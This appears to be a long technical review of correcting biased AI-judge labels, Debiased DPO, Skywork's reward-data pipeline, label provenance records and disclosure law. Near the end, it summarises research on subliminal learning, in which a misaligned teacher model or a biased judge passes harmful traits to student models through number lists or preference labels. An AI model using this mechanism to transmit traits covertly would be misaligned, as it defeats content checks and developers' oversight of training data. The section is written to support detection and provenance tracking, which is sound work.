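Developers most want help when they are testing a new model that is at least as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this case no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were even smaller.

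### What can spoil the correction

The 500 questions must be a random sample of the large set, not the difficult items that a developer sends to human labellers. If the gap on the difficult items were 20 points, the estimate would fall to 50%.

The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If annotators see the judge's choice first, they may anchor on it, which could shrink the gap from 8 points to 2 and raise the estimate to 68%. The developer would then have a biased estimate with a small standard error.

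A correct average can still hide errors within groups. Suppose the judge favours style A by 10 points too much on most questions but 10 points too little on the tenth that are about gift refunds. The average gap is still 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from the judge's figure for gift refunds makes that figure 18 points too low instead of 10. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the tuned method to separate groups of items, but each group then needs enough human labels. A random sample of 500 questions would include about 50 on gift refunds, which gives a standard error of about 6 points for that group.

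Another approach corrects for each kind of mistake separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the example with 20% disagreement, the judge chose A on 275 of the 305 questions where people did (90%) and on 70 of the 195 where people chose B (36%). The method assumes that these rates also hold on the large set, where the judge chose A 70% of the time. If they do, people would choose A on (0.70 − 0.36) / (0.90 − 0.36), or about 63%, of the questions in that set, which is close to the result from subtraction.

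Human labels are needed to tell whether a model judge's preference, such as one for long answers, is a bias or a preference that people share. Removing it without checking can make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, in which people also scored longer summaries higher. Adjusting for length lowered the method's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles.

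### Correcting the training loss

An estimate of the average is enough for testing a model, but DPO learns from individual pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Debiased DPO, which applies the same subtraction to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

For a pair of answers, ordinary DPO calculates how far the model being trained has moved towards answer 1 since it started:

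u = β × [ln(π(answer 1) / π(answer 2)) − ln(π₀(answer 1) / π₀(answer 2))]

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the frozen starting copy gives the same answer, and β sets how closely training keeps π to π₀. If answer 1 is labelled better, the loss is ln(1 + e^−u), which falls as u rises. If answer 2 is labelled better, the loss is ln(1 + e^u).

Debiased DPO uses this loss twice:

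debiased loss = average loss over the N pairs with AI labels − average over the n human-labelled pairs of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The first average is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second is the correction, and it requires the AI to label the n human-labelled pairs too. The difference in brackets is zero when the two labels for a pair agree. When they disagree, it equals the lead that the model being trained gives to the human's choice, so training can lower the debiased loss by increasing that lead.

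Suppose many pairs offer "14 days" against "about a week", and the AI labeller prefers "14 days" in 40% of them. In a random sample of these pairs, people prefer it in 90%. If the model being trained treats all these pairs alike, the correction adds the 50-point difference, and the debiased loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for "14 days" is 90%. With ordinary DPO on the AI labels, that preference would settle at 40%.

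However, the correction keeps pushing when ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. As u rises, the ordinary DPO loss for a correctly ranked pair flattens, and at u = 3 its slope is only about a twentieth of the correction's, which is constant. A model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by exaggerating its lead on the few pairs where people overruled the AI. The theory avoids this by assuming limits on the rewards and the model's flexibility, but a real training run would need to stop early or reduce the weight on the correction.

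The weight w corrects for the difference when the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in a pair. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. If both answers are twice as likely under the first model, the pair counts four times. These weights can become extreme for long answers. If the first model gives every token a probability only 1% higher, a pair of 200-token answers gets a weight of more than 50. The weight also adjusts only for differences between answers, not questions, so human preferences about coding questions would not correct a judge's bias on refund questions.

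### When the guarantee fails

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best possible one. Apart from constants, it is:

1/(βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated weights)]

Here v measures how flexible the model is, ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and ε is a minimum for the weights and for the starting model's probabilities. The middle term shows that fewer human labels are needed when disagreement is low. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels give the same limit.

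The proof depends on conditions that real pipelines may not meet. A single reward function must account for everyone's preferences through the formula used by ordinary reward models. If some customers firmly prefer brief answers and others detailed ones, the method can at best recover their combined preference. Every kind of answer in the AI-labelled set must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled one, or the weights become unreliable. The human comparisons must also be independent, and they aren't if several workers paste the task into the same chatbot. Even if these conditions hold, the limit grows with the model's flexibility, so it may be too loose to be informative for a language model with billions of parameters.

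### What the experiments tested

In the three main experiments, Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in a preference dataset. They then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with ordinary DPO on a fully correct set. In a fourth experiment, Qwen3-1.7B served as the weak judge and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table gives win rates at the setting with the least random answers. The opponents differ between tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

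| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction clearly beat mixing the human and model labels. But randomly reversing labels introduces noise rather than bias, and only the fourth experiment used a judge with systematic biases. In that experiment, the correction closed the smallest share of the gap.

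The results also lack a comparison with ordinary DPO on the human labels alone. This matters because, when estimating an average, a plain correction with 40% disagreement is less precise than using the human labels alone. Debiased DPO has no equivalent of λ to reduce the judge's influence. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) presents an earlier method that includes such a weight in its training loss and can return to human labels alone when the predictions are poor.

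The experiments also did not test w, since the human-labelled pairs came from the same source as the rest and needed no reweighting. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. People supplied the correct labels for the summaries and the main dialogue test, but GPT-4o-mini supplied them for the film reviews. Every outcome was scored automatically, and the fourth experiment used the same Qwen3-30B for scoring that had replaced the human labellers.

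### A version without the reward formula

Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the starting model's. During training, both models answer the same prompts and an AI judge compares their answers. DIPO then estimates the judge's bias from existing human-labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the two models are likely to produce. It subtracts this bias from the new model's win rate according to the judge, updates the model and repeats the process.

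DIPO does not require that a single reward function explain people's choices. It also has some protection against errors in the judge and the weights, because one of the main error terms is the product of the two errors and is close to zero if either of them is. Its drawback is that the model must generate new answers throughout training.

DIPO's results were weaker than those of Debiased DPO. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while training on entirely correct labels reached 85.3%. An existing method with no bias correction scored 73.1%. A variant called DIPO+ reached 77.6%, so some of the available gain came from the extra weight it gives the human labels.

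These "human" labels also came from models. In the main summary and dialogue tests, Qwen3-1.7B both supplied the labels and judged the results. A further test used Qwen3-30B as the flawed AI judge, although the Debiased DPO experiment had used it in place of people. The tests therefore show that the method can move a model towards a chosen labeller's preferences, but they don't show how well it recovers people's preferences.

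### Guiding the labels instead of correcting them

Correcting the average does not change the judge's individual labels. In the opening example, the developer learns that about 8,000 too many labels favour style A, but not which labels are wrong. Human labels can also guide models during labelling, so that fewer individual labels are wrong.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project used a small human-labelled set to correct a large model-labelled one when training eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source. They kept a human-verified gold set, used mainly for validation, separate from a model-labelled silver set used for training.

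The gold labels are human judgements made with evidence and assistance. For each pair, a model first generated a description covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should offer, and how to decide between the two. Annotators could correct these descriptions and consult search engines or AI assistants. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code, but they could not leave the whole decision to a model.

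The developers then ran eight rounds of the following process:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver set and kept the version that scored best on the gold set.
2. They looked for gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from an unverified pool. A pair it got wrong brought in up to eight others, while a correct pair brought in up to four when the model was unsure and as few as one when it was confident.
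3. For each retrieved pair, they found similar gold pairs and put them, with their human labels, into the prompts of several language models. Each model labelled the pair repeatedly and kept its most common answer, and the developers combined the results across models.
4. They added the new model labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

This produced about a million pairs. The developers then processed tens of millions more without human involvement, using two filters. The first kept a pair if the best reward model gave its existing label a probability above 50%, and sent the rest to language models for relabelling with gold examples in the prompt. The second kept a pair if a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, agreed with the existing label and so did either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this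 way without any new labelling.

The first filter accepts any pair whose existing label the reward model considers more than 50% likely to be right, so 51% is enough. If a model preferred "about a week" and the reward model has the same weakness, the mistake passes without review. The final dataset has 26 million pairs. The developers also tried reversing the labels of the 14 million discarded pairs and adding those that then seemed right. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many discarded labels were wrong rather than just uncertain.

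### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the process left out to see which ones mattered. Letting language models filter the new pairs without human guidance raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the labelling models similar gold examples gained 0.9 points over plain model labelling, so guidance recovered part of the benefit of human work at much lower cost.

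The amount of help that annotators received made a large difference:

| How people labelled the new pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw the model's description of the task | 72.1 |
| Followed the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different subset of pairs under each condition. Before this test, reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labelling could come from the difference in subsets alone. The gain of 3.2 from the full protocol is much harder to explain that way. It supports spending money on checking each label carefully, at least when the benchmarks measure factual correctness as well as taste. On questions of tone, a model-written description could bias annotators towards the model's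 judgement, and these scores might not show it.

In an early version of the dataset, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the original reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The developers found it impractical to repeat the whole process, so these experiments do not show whether later rounds needed as much human work as the first.

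### Is the gold set still a fair test?

A validation set is useful because the model has not learned from it. The gold set was kept out of the basic training step but still influenced training. It determined which version of the reward model to keep and which pairs to retrieve, and its labels appeared in the prompts that produced the silver labels. The separate reward model used for filtering was trained on the gold set, and some comparison runs trained on gold and silver pairs together.

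Suppose the reward model wrongly prefers "about a week" in one gold pair. The process retrieves up to eight similar pairs and shows the labelling models gold examples that resemble them, probably including the original pair. The labelling models follow the human label, the reward model trains on their labels, and in the next round it gets the gold pair right. Its gold score rises whether it has learned something general about refund times or only about that small group of questions.

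A mistake in the gold set would spread in the same way. If the reviewer had typed "41 days" instead of "14 days", the process could copy that mistaken preference into eight silver pairs, and the model would score higher on the gold set for learning it.

People's choices made outside the process are better evidence. On PPE Preference, the 8-billion-parameter model matched human choices 77.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the earlier Skywork model of the same size. The developers also ran occasional checks on an internal human-labelled set, but these did not affect how the process ran. A developer copying the method should keep such a set out of both the prompts and the training data.

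The same problem affects a later correction. In the opening example, a judge that has seen the human labels, or close copies of them, might be off by only 2 points on the gold questions but by 8 points elsewhere. The corrected estimate would then be 68% instead of 62%. Another disadvantage of Skywork's gold pairs is that they are not a random sample of the 40 million.

In *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use the same human labels for both training and correction. They divide the labelled items into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts. They then measure each model's errors on the part it has not seen and use the average of these errors for the correction. With 500 labelled questions, each model would learn from 450 and be tested on the other 50. In their experiments, including one on deforestation with as few as 319 labels, this gave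 more precise estimates than using some labels only for training and the rest only for correction.

When a judge's prompt includes human-labelled examples, the developer can apply the same idea by leaving one part of the examples out of the prompt at a time. Near-copies of a question should go in the same part, or the judge will still see the answer. In the full method, all ten versions of the judge label the large set, which multiplies the cost of AI labels by ten. Keeping a random sample of the human-labelled examples out of every prompt is simpler, and may be cheaper when the large set has millions of items.

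Guidance and correction can then complement each other. If guidance cut a judge's disagreement with people from 32% to 23%, the tuned correction would make 500 human labels as useful as about 680 on their own, instead of 550.

All of these methods need both the model's label and the human label for the same item. If a pipeline overwrites the judge's choice whenever a person corrects it, the developer in the opening example knows only that the judge prefers A on 70% of the large set and that people prefer it on 61% of the small one. Subtracting the 9-point difference from 70% gives the same 61%, with the same standard error as the human labels alone. The developer could run the judge again on the 500 questions if the same model, prompt and examples are still available.

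## What must a dataset record about the origin of each label?

To rerun a judge, a developer has to know exactly which model, prompt and examples produced its labels. Many datasets record far less, sometimes only a tag for whether each row is synthetic.

A row in the refund dataset can contain a question, an answer, a correction and a preference. If each of these can come from a person or a model, there are 16 possible combinations. A tag that means "a model produced some part of this row" has the same value for 15 of them, and so does a tag that means "a person produced some part of this row". Neither tag distinguishes a sentence that a person wrote and a model polished from one the model invented, or identifies the model.

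*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, uses "provenance" only for where data came from and "lineage" for how it changed afterwards. The refund correction needs both, because the reviewer's "14 days" had a clear origin and then a model changed it. The survey divides data sources into six levels of detail, from the open web down to single tokens. Labels don't have their own level, but the survey describes a method that links each silver label to the gold labels behind it.

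### A record for the refund answer

One solution is to treat every value as a separate item with its own ID. For the refund case, with invented details, the record could look like this:

| ID | Value | Producer | Inputs | Date | Parent | Did the person see a model's suggestion first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | "How long do refunds take?" | Customer 8841 | None | 2 March | None | No |
| A1 | "Refunds take 5 days." | Support model, version 2.1 | Q1, prompt 7 | 2 March | None | Not applicable |
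| A2 | "Refunds take 14 days." | Reviewer 12 | Q1, A1, refund policy | 4 March | A1 | Yes, A1 |
| P1 | A2 is better than A1 | Pairing script, version 3 | A1, A2 | 4 March | None | Not applicable |
| A3 | "You'll have your refund in about a week." | Rewriting model, version 4.0 | A2, prompt 9 (friendlier tone) | 8 September | A2 | Not applicable |

The inputs are everything the producer worked from, and the parent is the earlier value that the new one replaces. For example, A2 has three inputs but only one parent.

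The preference P1 points to A1 and A2 by ID instead of copying their text. When the model writes A3, P1 still compares "14 days" with "5 days". A developer who wants a preference between A3 and A1 has to create a new one and record who or what produced it. A "reviewed" mark should also point to A2 by ID.

P1 also shows why the producer field needs more than two options. The reviewer corrected the answer, and a script inferred that she preferred her version. That inference is reasonable, but she did not compare two answers under a preference protocol, and a developer may want to treat inferred preferences differently from preferences recorded in such a comparison.

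The last column records whether the labeller saw a model's answer first, because seeing one can anchor their judgment. Reviewers must see an answer to correct it, so "yes" is not a criticism of the reviewer here, who could also check the answer against the refund policy. The field covers only what the labelling software displayed. If a worker may have used a chatbot in another window, the accurate entry is still "none shown", and any statement from the worker is stored separately.

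With this record, a developer can search for every value that a model produced from a human-made one and no person has reviewed since. The developer can find A3 this way without knowing the shop's policy. The search would also find a faithful rewrite such as "You'll have your refund in 14 days!", so it narrows down what to check but doesn't show which values are wrong.

A model's name alone is too vague for the producer field. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited their own pipeline, which generates synthetic Japanese speech about patient handovers between care workers. All 113 clips in the sample had linked audio, transcripts, notes and fact checklists. But the pipeline had stored the generators' names as floating aliases, which a supplier can redirect to a newer model. It had not recorded which versions of the speech software and code produced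 the clips, and one checking prompt had no version number. Even with full access to their own files, the researchers could not establish exactly how the pipeline had made the clips. They examined only one pipeline. They also work for a company that may charge for access to the data, though the faults they report are in their own work.

### Working rules

The first of five rules for keeping such a record intact is to append new values and never overwrite old ones. The dataset keeps a pointer to the current answer. When a rewrite, A3, replaces answer A2, the pointer moves to A3 and A2 stays in the dataset. If the rewrite is wrong, the developer moves the pointer back to A2.

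Keeping these records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as the 30-day limit on customer feedback that one company described to Kapania and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to erase the text and the person's identity but keep an empty entry, so that the parent field of later values still points to something. The developer must also find everything derived from the erased text, which the parent and input fields make possible. Moving the text to an archive doesn't count as deletion if someone can restore it.

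The second rule is to store a model's label in a separate field from the human label. This rule has the firmest basis of the five, because the methods that correct a judge need both labels for the same item. It also protects correct human labels that a model wrongly disputes, which were common in the experiment by Nahum and colleagues.

A dataset must also keep provenance through merges and exports. When three annotators' votes become one majority label, the merged label should list all three votes as inputs. When a developer exports preference pairs for DPO, the IDs can go in an extra column or a companion file.

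Public datasets are often poorly documented. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and reported in 2024 that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and gave the wrong licence for many others. The origin of each label is unlikely to be recorded more reliably, since a licence is only a single fact about a whole dataset.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 83 widely used datasets for fine-tuning and other post-training. Language models read each dataset's documentation to identify its sources, then did the same for those sources, which produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. In 17 of the original 83, more than 1% of the examples were exact duplicates that had arrived by different routes. In open-instruct-v1, the share was 46.48%, because the dataset included the same source more than once. If a repeated example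 contains a model's mistake, the mistake counts several times in training.

The audit probably misses some links because it could find only documented sources. Models also did most of the reading, and experts reviewed only the extractions with low confidence scores.

In *OriginBlame*, Xue (2026) tested a tool that tracks authors while a pipeline processes their text. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, removing an author's work with only dataset-level records meant deleting up to 101 times as much as necessary, compared with 1.3 times when each row had its own record. Tracking slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in one common data library and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another, so the slowdown is a weak reason for not keeping such records.

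However, the tool would not have preserved the refund correction. It links original sources to the final output but leaves out the steps between them. A developer could see that the reviewer's file had contributed to "about a week", but not that a model had rewritten her answer. The tool identifies each row by a hash, a short code computed from the row's content that changes if any character does. When a row no longer matches its old hash, an optional function looks for an earlier row with a similar meaning and copies that row's sources. "Refunds take 14 days" and "You'll have your refund in about a week" may well be similar enough for the function to list the reviewer as the source of the model's sentence.

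The fourth rule is to fail the build, meaning that the program that assembles the training files stops if provenance is missing. It can run these checks automatically:

- Every value has a producer, or the explicit entry "unknown".
- Every parent and input ID leads to an existing entry.
- Every human value that went in either comes out or appears on a list of deliberate exclusions.
- Every "reviewed" mark has the same hash as the text it is attached to.

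The last check would have caught the refund rewrite if the dataset had marked the answer as reviewed. The entry "unknown" matters because software often fills an empty field with a default, and a default of "human" would record unknown origins as human. There is no controlled evidence that stopping the build works better than a warning, but people can easily ignore a warning under the kind of deadlines that practitioners described to Kapania and colleagues.

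The fifth rule is to keep a human-labelled test set out of generation and training. Li and colleagues found questions from public tests in 19 datasets. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its developers had inherited these questions from earlier datasets. A model trained on this data could score well on Omni-Math by remembering answers.

A pipeline may have generated several rows from the same original, so developers need to set those rows aside together. Chang and Zhu divided their 32 hand-written scenarios between training, development and testing, so all the clips from a scenario went into the same split. In the refund dataset, a developer can trace each answer through its parents and inputs to the customer's question and keep everything derived from that question in one split. Developers must also keep the test labels out of judges'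 prompts.

| Rule | What it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Append, never overwrite | A rewrite erasing "14 days" | Engineering judgement |
| Give model labels their own field | Losing the pairs of labels needed to correct a judge | Mathematics and experiments |
| Carry provenance through merges and exports | Hidden duplicates and lost sources | Audits of the problem, one test of a tool |
| Fail the build if provenance is missing | A gradual loss that nobody notices | Engineering judgement, some support from interviews |
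| Keep a human test set apart | Inflated scores | Audits and the logic of testing |
| Record whether the person saw a suggestion | Mistaking a model's view for a person's | A controlled experiment on anchoring |

### Writing the record in a standard format

A private format is enough inside one company, but a dataset that others will reuse benefits from a shared one. The most general is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes the history of data, documents or other objects with three basic concepts. An entity is a thing, such as an answer or a prompt. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity or entity.

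In the refund case, A2 and A3 are entities, and the September rewrite is an activity that used A2 and prompt 9 to generate A3. The model that did the rewrite is the agent associated with that activity, and PROV can also represent the model as acting on behalf of the shop's data team. A wasDerivedFrom link connects A3 directly to A2.

PROV can also represent the order in which a person saw things. If a reviewer labels an item alone, sees a model's suggestion and then revises her label, the record has two activities, one that used only the item and one that also used the suggestion. But PROV has no built-in way to record whether a derived text kept a particular fact. A3 derives from A2 whether the period promised in A3 is 14 days or about a week, so the developer still needs to test the content.

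Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes machine-learning datasets so that software can find and load them. It covers the files, their tables and the columns of each table, and an extension adds information such as how people annotated the data. A developer can use Croissant to declare that one column contains a label and another contains the ID of its producer. Other people's software can then find the origin of each label if the developer created and filled in the producer column. Without that column, a description such as "crowd workers annotated this dataset" applies to every row, including those a model has since relabelled.

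The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. The standards cover a dataset's source, provenance and permitted uses, with fields such as the issuer, the dates and the method of generation. They help a company decide whether it may buy or use a dataset. Since the fields describe the dataset as a whole, they cannot show that a particular row has a human question and a model's answer. A developer could publish the human and model-made parts as separate datasets, but this does not work when a single row contains both.

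These standards therefore complement each other. PROV can describe the history of a single label, Croissant can point software to that history, and the Alliance's fields can summarise the whole dataset for a buyer. None of them can supply information that the pipeline failed to record.

### Does provenance help people find wrong labels?

In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called INSPECTOR. They generated new training texts by making mechanical changes to existing ones, such as deleting words or swapping in synonyms, and kept the original labels. Some changes made the label wrong. For example, a review saying a film "ends up being surprisingly dull" is negative, but deleting "dull" makes it sound positive while its label stays negative.

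Fifteen computer science students had up to 20 minutes per task to pick out texts with correct labels. Each worked on one dataset with INSPECTOR and on another with a plain version of the tool. INSPECTOR could group texts by the change that produced them or by linguistic features of the original. It also showed scores for grammar, fluency and label quality, and a label predicted by GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | Texts found, plain tool | Texts found, INSPECTOR | Accuracy, plain tool | Accuracy, INSPECTOR |
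|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 | 277 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Hate speech | 63 | 259 | 89.1% | 90.0% |

The tool made the students faster but no better at judging a label. They found three to four times as many texts with it, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. If the accuracy figures apply to the texts they selected, the 277 film reviews would include about 41 mistakes, compared with about 10 among the 82. A developer would accept the extra mistakes if a large dataset mattered more than getting every refund time right.

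Part of the gain came from approving texts in groups, which 11 of the 15 students did, typically after checking a few examples from a group. This works well if a type of change nearly always preserves the label, but a few exceptions among many good cases are easy to miss. For example, a request for a friendlier tone probably leaves most answers correct, so someone who checked five rewrites and approved the rest could easily approve an incorrect one, such as "about a week".

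The study also doesn't isolate the effect of provenance, because the plain tool lacked the quality scores and GPT-3.5's predictions as well as the grouping. Seeing a model's label could have anchored the students. The best evidence for provenance itself is the students' ratings. On a seven-point scale, they gave 4.5 to grouping by the change that produced a text, and 4.3 to both the quality scores and the model's predictions. They gave only 1.9 to grouping by linguistic features, and one student could not see how those features related to label quality.

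This suggests that the most useful thing to record is the step that produced a value. When a customer complains about the answer "about a week", the developer can find every other answer from the September rewrite and check those first. If the dataset records only that the answers are synthetic, the developer has no reason to check one batch before another.

### Why the generator's identity matters

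*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to record the source of an example even after people have checked its content. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards.

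Harmful traits also spread in this way. Earlier training had made one teacher misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers. Students trained on that teacher's numbers gave such answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, and mostly failed when they did not. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started training from the same initial weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a small change d in the shared weights gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size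 η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

s = η × JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the change that created the trait is:

d · s = η × |Jd|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, d no longer describes the difference between the two models and the argument fails. The argument also covers only small changes and direct imitation, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be in practice.

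Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of that addition. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

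The prompt also mattered, since at rank 32 the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but they could not test the OpenAI models, where the original effect was strongest and most consistent, because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Their title is therefore too broad, although the results do show that sharing a base model is not enough to cause the effect.

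A judge can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B write lists of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each prompt, the preferred list was the one whose probability rose most when the judge had this instruction. They trained one student on these preferences with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The two students' preference for the animal differed by 13.3 points for cats and 13.2 for lions, but only 1.4 for pandas.

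Most pipelines use the judge's written choice rather than its internal probabilities, and when the judge wrote its choice, the effect was weak and inconsistent. When an instruction was the only source of the judge's bias, students trained on its written choices usually showed less preference for the animal than students trained on the reversed labels. The paper's claim that the signal strengthens over repeated rounds held for fine-tuning on the preferred lists, but with DPO the difference between the students shrank in the second round for all three animals.

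*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended the test to reinforcement learning. Student models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the text. Again, the score was a probability, not a written verdict. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. They excluded two because the students could not produce valid text, and found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46.

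These shifts were small. The researchers give an example equivalent to two equally likely animals moving to chances of 51% and 49%. The animal that students named in their own answers changed in only two of the 12 combinations where the researchers examined those answers, which could be chance. But when the judge preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the shift appeared in the students' answers in four of 12 combinations.

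The researchers detected no transfer from judges in a different model family or from larger judges, even those in the student's own family. A producer field that contains only "Qwen" or "Llama" would therefore miss the distinction that mattered in these tests. The field should give the exact model and version, the base model it came from if the supplier reveals it, and any standing instructions, because many of these teachers and judges got their trait from an instruction alone.

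The practical risk to the shop is probably low, because these experiments gave models strong artificial preferences and the results depended on the training settings. But if someone later discovers that the rewriting model had a harmful trait, checking the text of its answers may not reveal which ones could pass it on. The developer would need to remove everything that model wrote or judged, which is possible only if the dataset records the model used for each answer and judgment.

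### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where providers report whether they generated such data or had it generated, what type it was (such as text or images), and which models produced it.

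California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary includes the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. For labelled data, developers must state what types of label they used, but not who assigned them. They need only state whether they used synthetic data generation, and can choose whether to explain why.

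The EU summary is more informative because it names the generating models, so outsiders get a first indication of which other models might share their traits. Neither law requires developers to disclose the origin of individual labels. The shop's developers could truthfully write the same disclosure before and after the September rewrite, since they used synthetic data both times and the summary has no place to record a lost correction. Developers may also leave out AI feedback if, like several of the people Kapania and colleagues interviewed, they do not think of a model's scores as synthetic data.

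The law can reasonably require less than a full record, because publishing the history of every label could expose annotators, customers and trade secrets. A developer who records the origin of each label can produce a summary by counting entries, but nobody can rebuild the full record from a summary.

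## Can the origin of a label be established when no record was kept?

Developers who inherit a dataset without a record of its origin have to infer the origin from the contents. They can sometimes identify the source of a single text, because a page contains hundreds of word choices to examine. A preference label records only one choice, between A and B, so developers have to examine many labels together to identify their source, and even then they may not succeed.

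### How much web text comes from models?

The largest body of undocumented text is the public web, the main source of pre-training data. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots in the Common Crawl archive. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random sample.

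According to the methodology, the result for any single page should not be treated as definitive. On 62,370 pages, Open Pangram and the same company's commercial detector agreed 96% of the time. Both detectors classify most pages as human, so high agreement is expected even by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, which implies that two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 90% of the time.

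In a newer study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) arrived at a much higher figure. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that about 24% contained model-written or model-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%. They also used Open Pangram, with a second detector for English, but corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They treated flags on pages archived before 2022 as false alarms, because those pages contain hardly any model-written text, and used texts of known origin to estimate how much model-written text the detectors miss.

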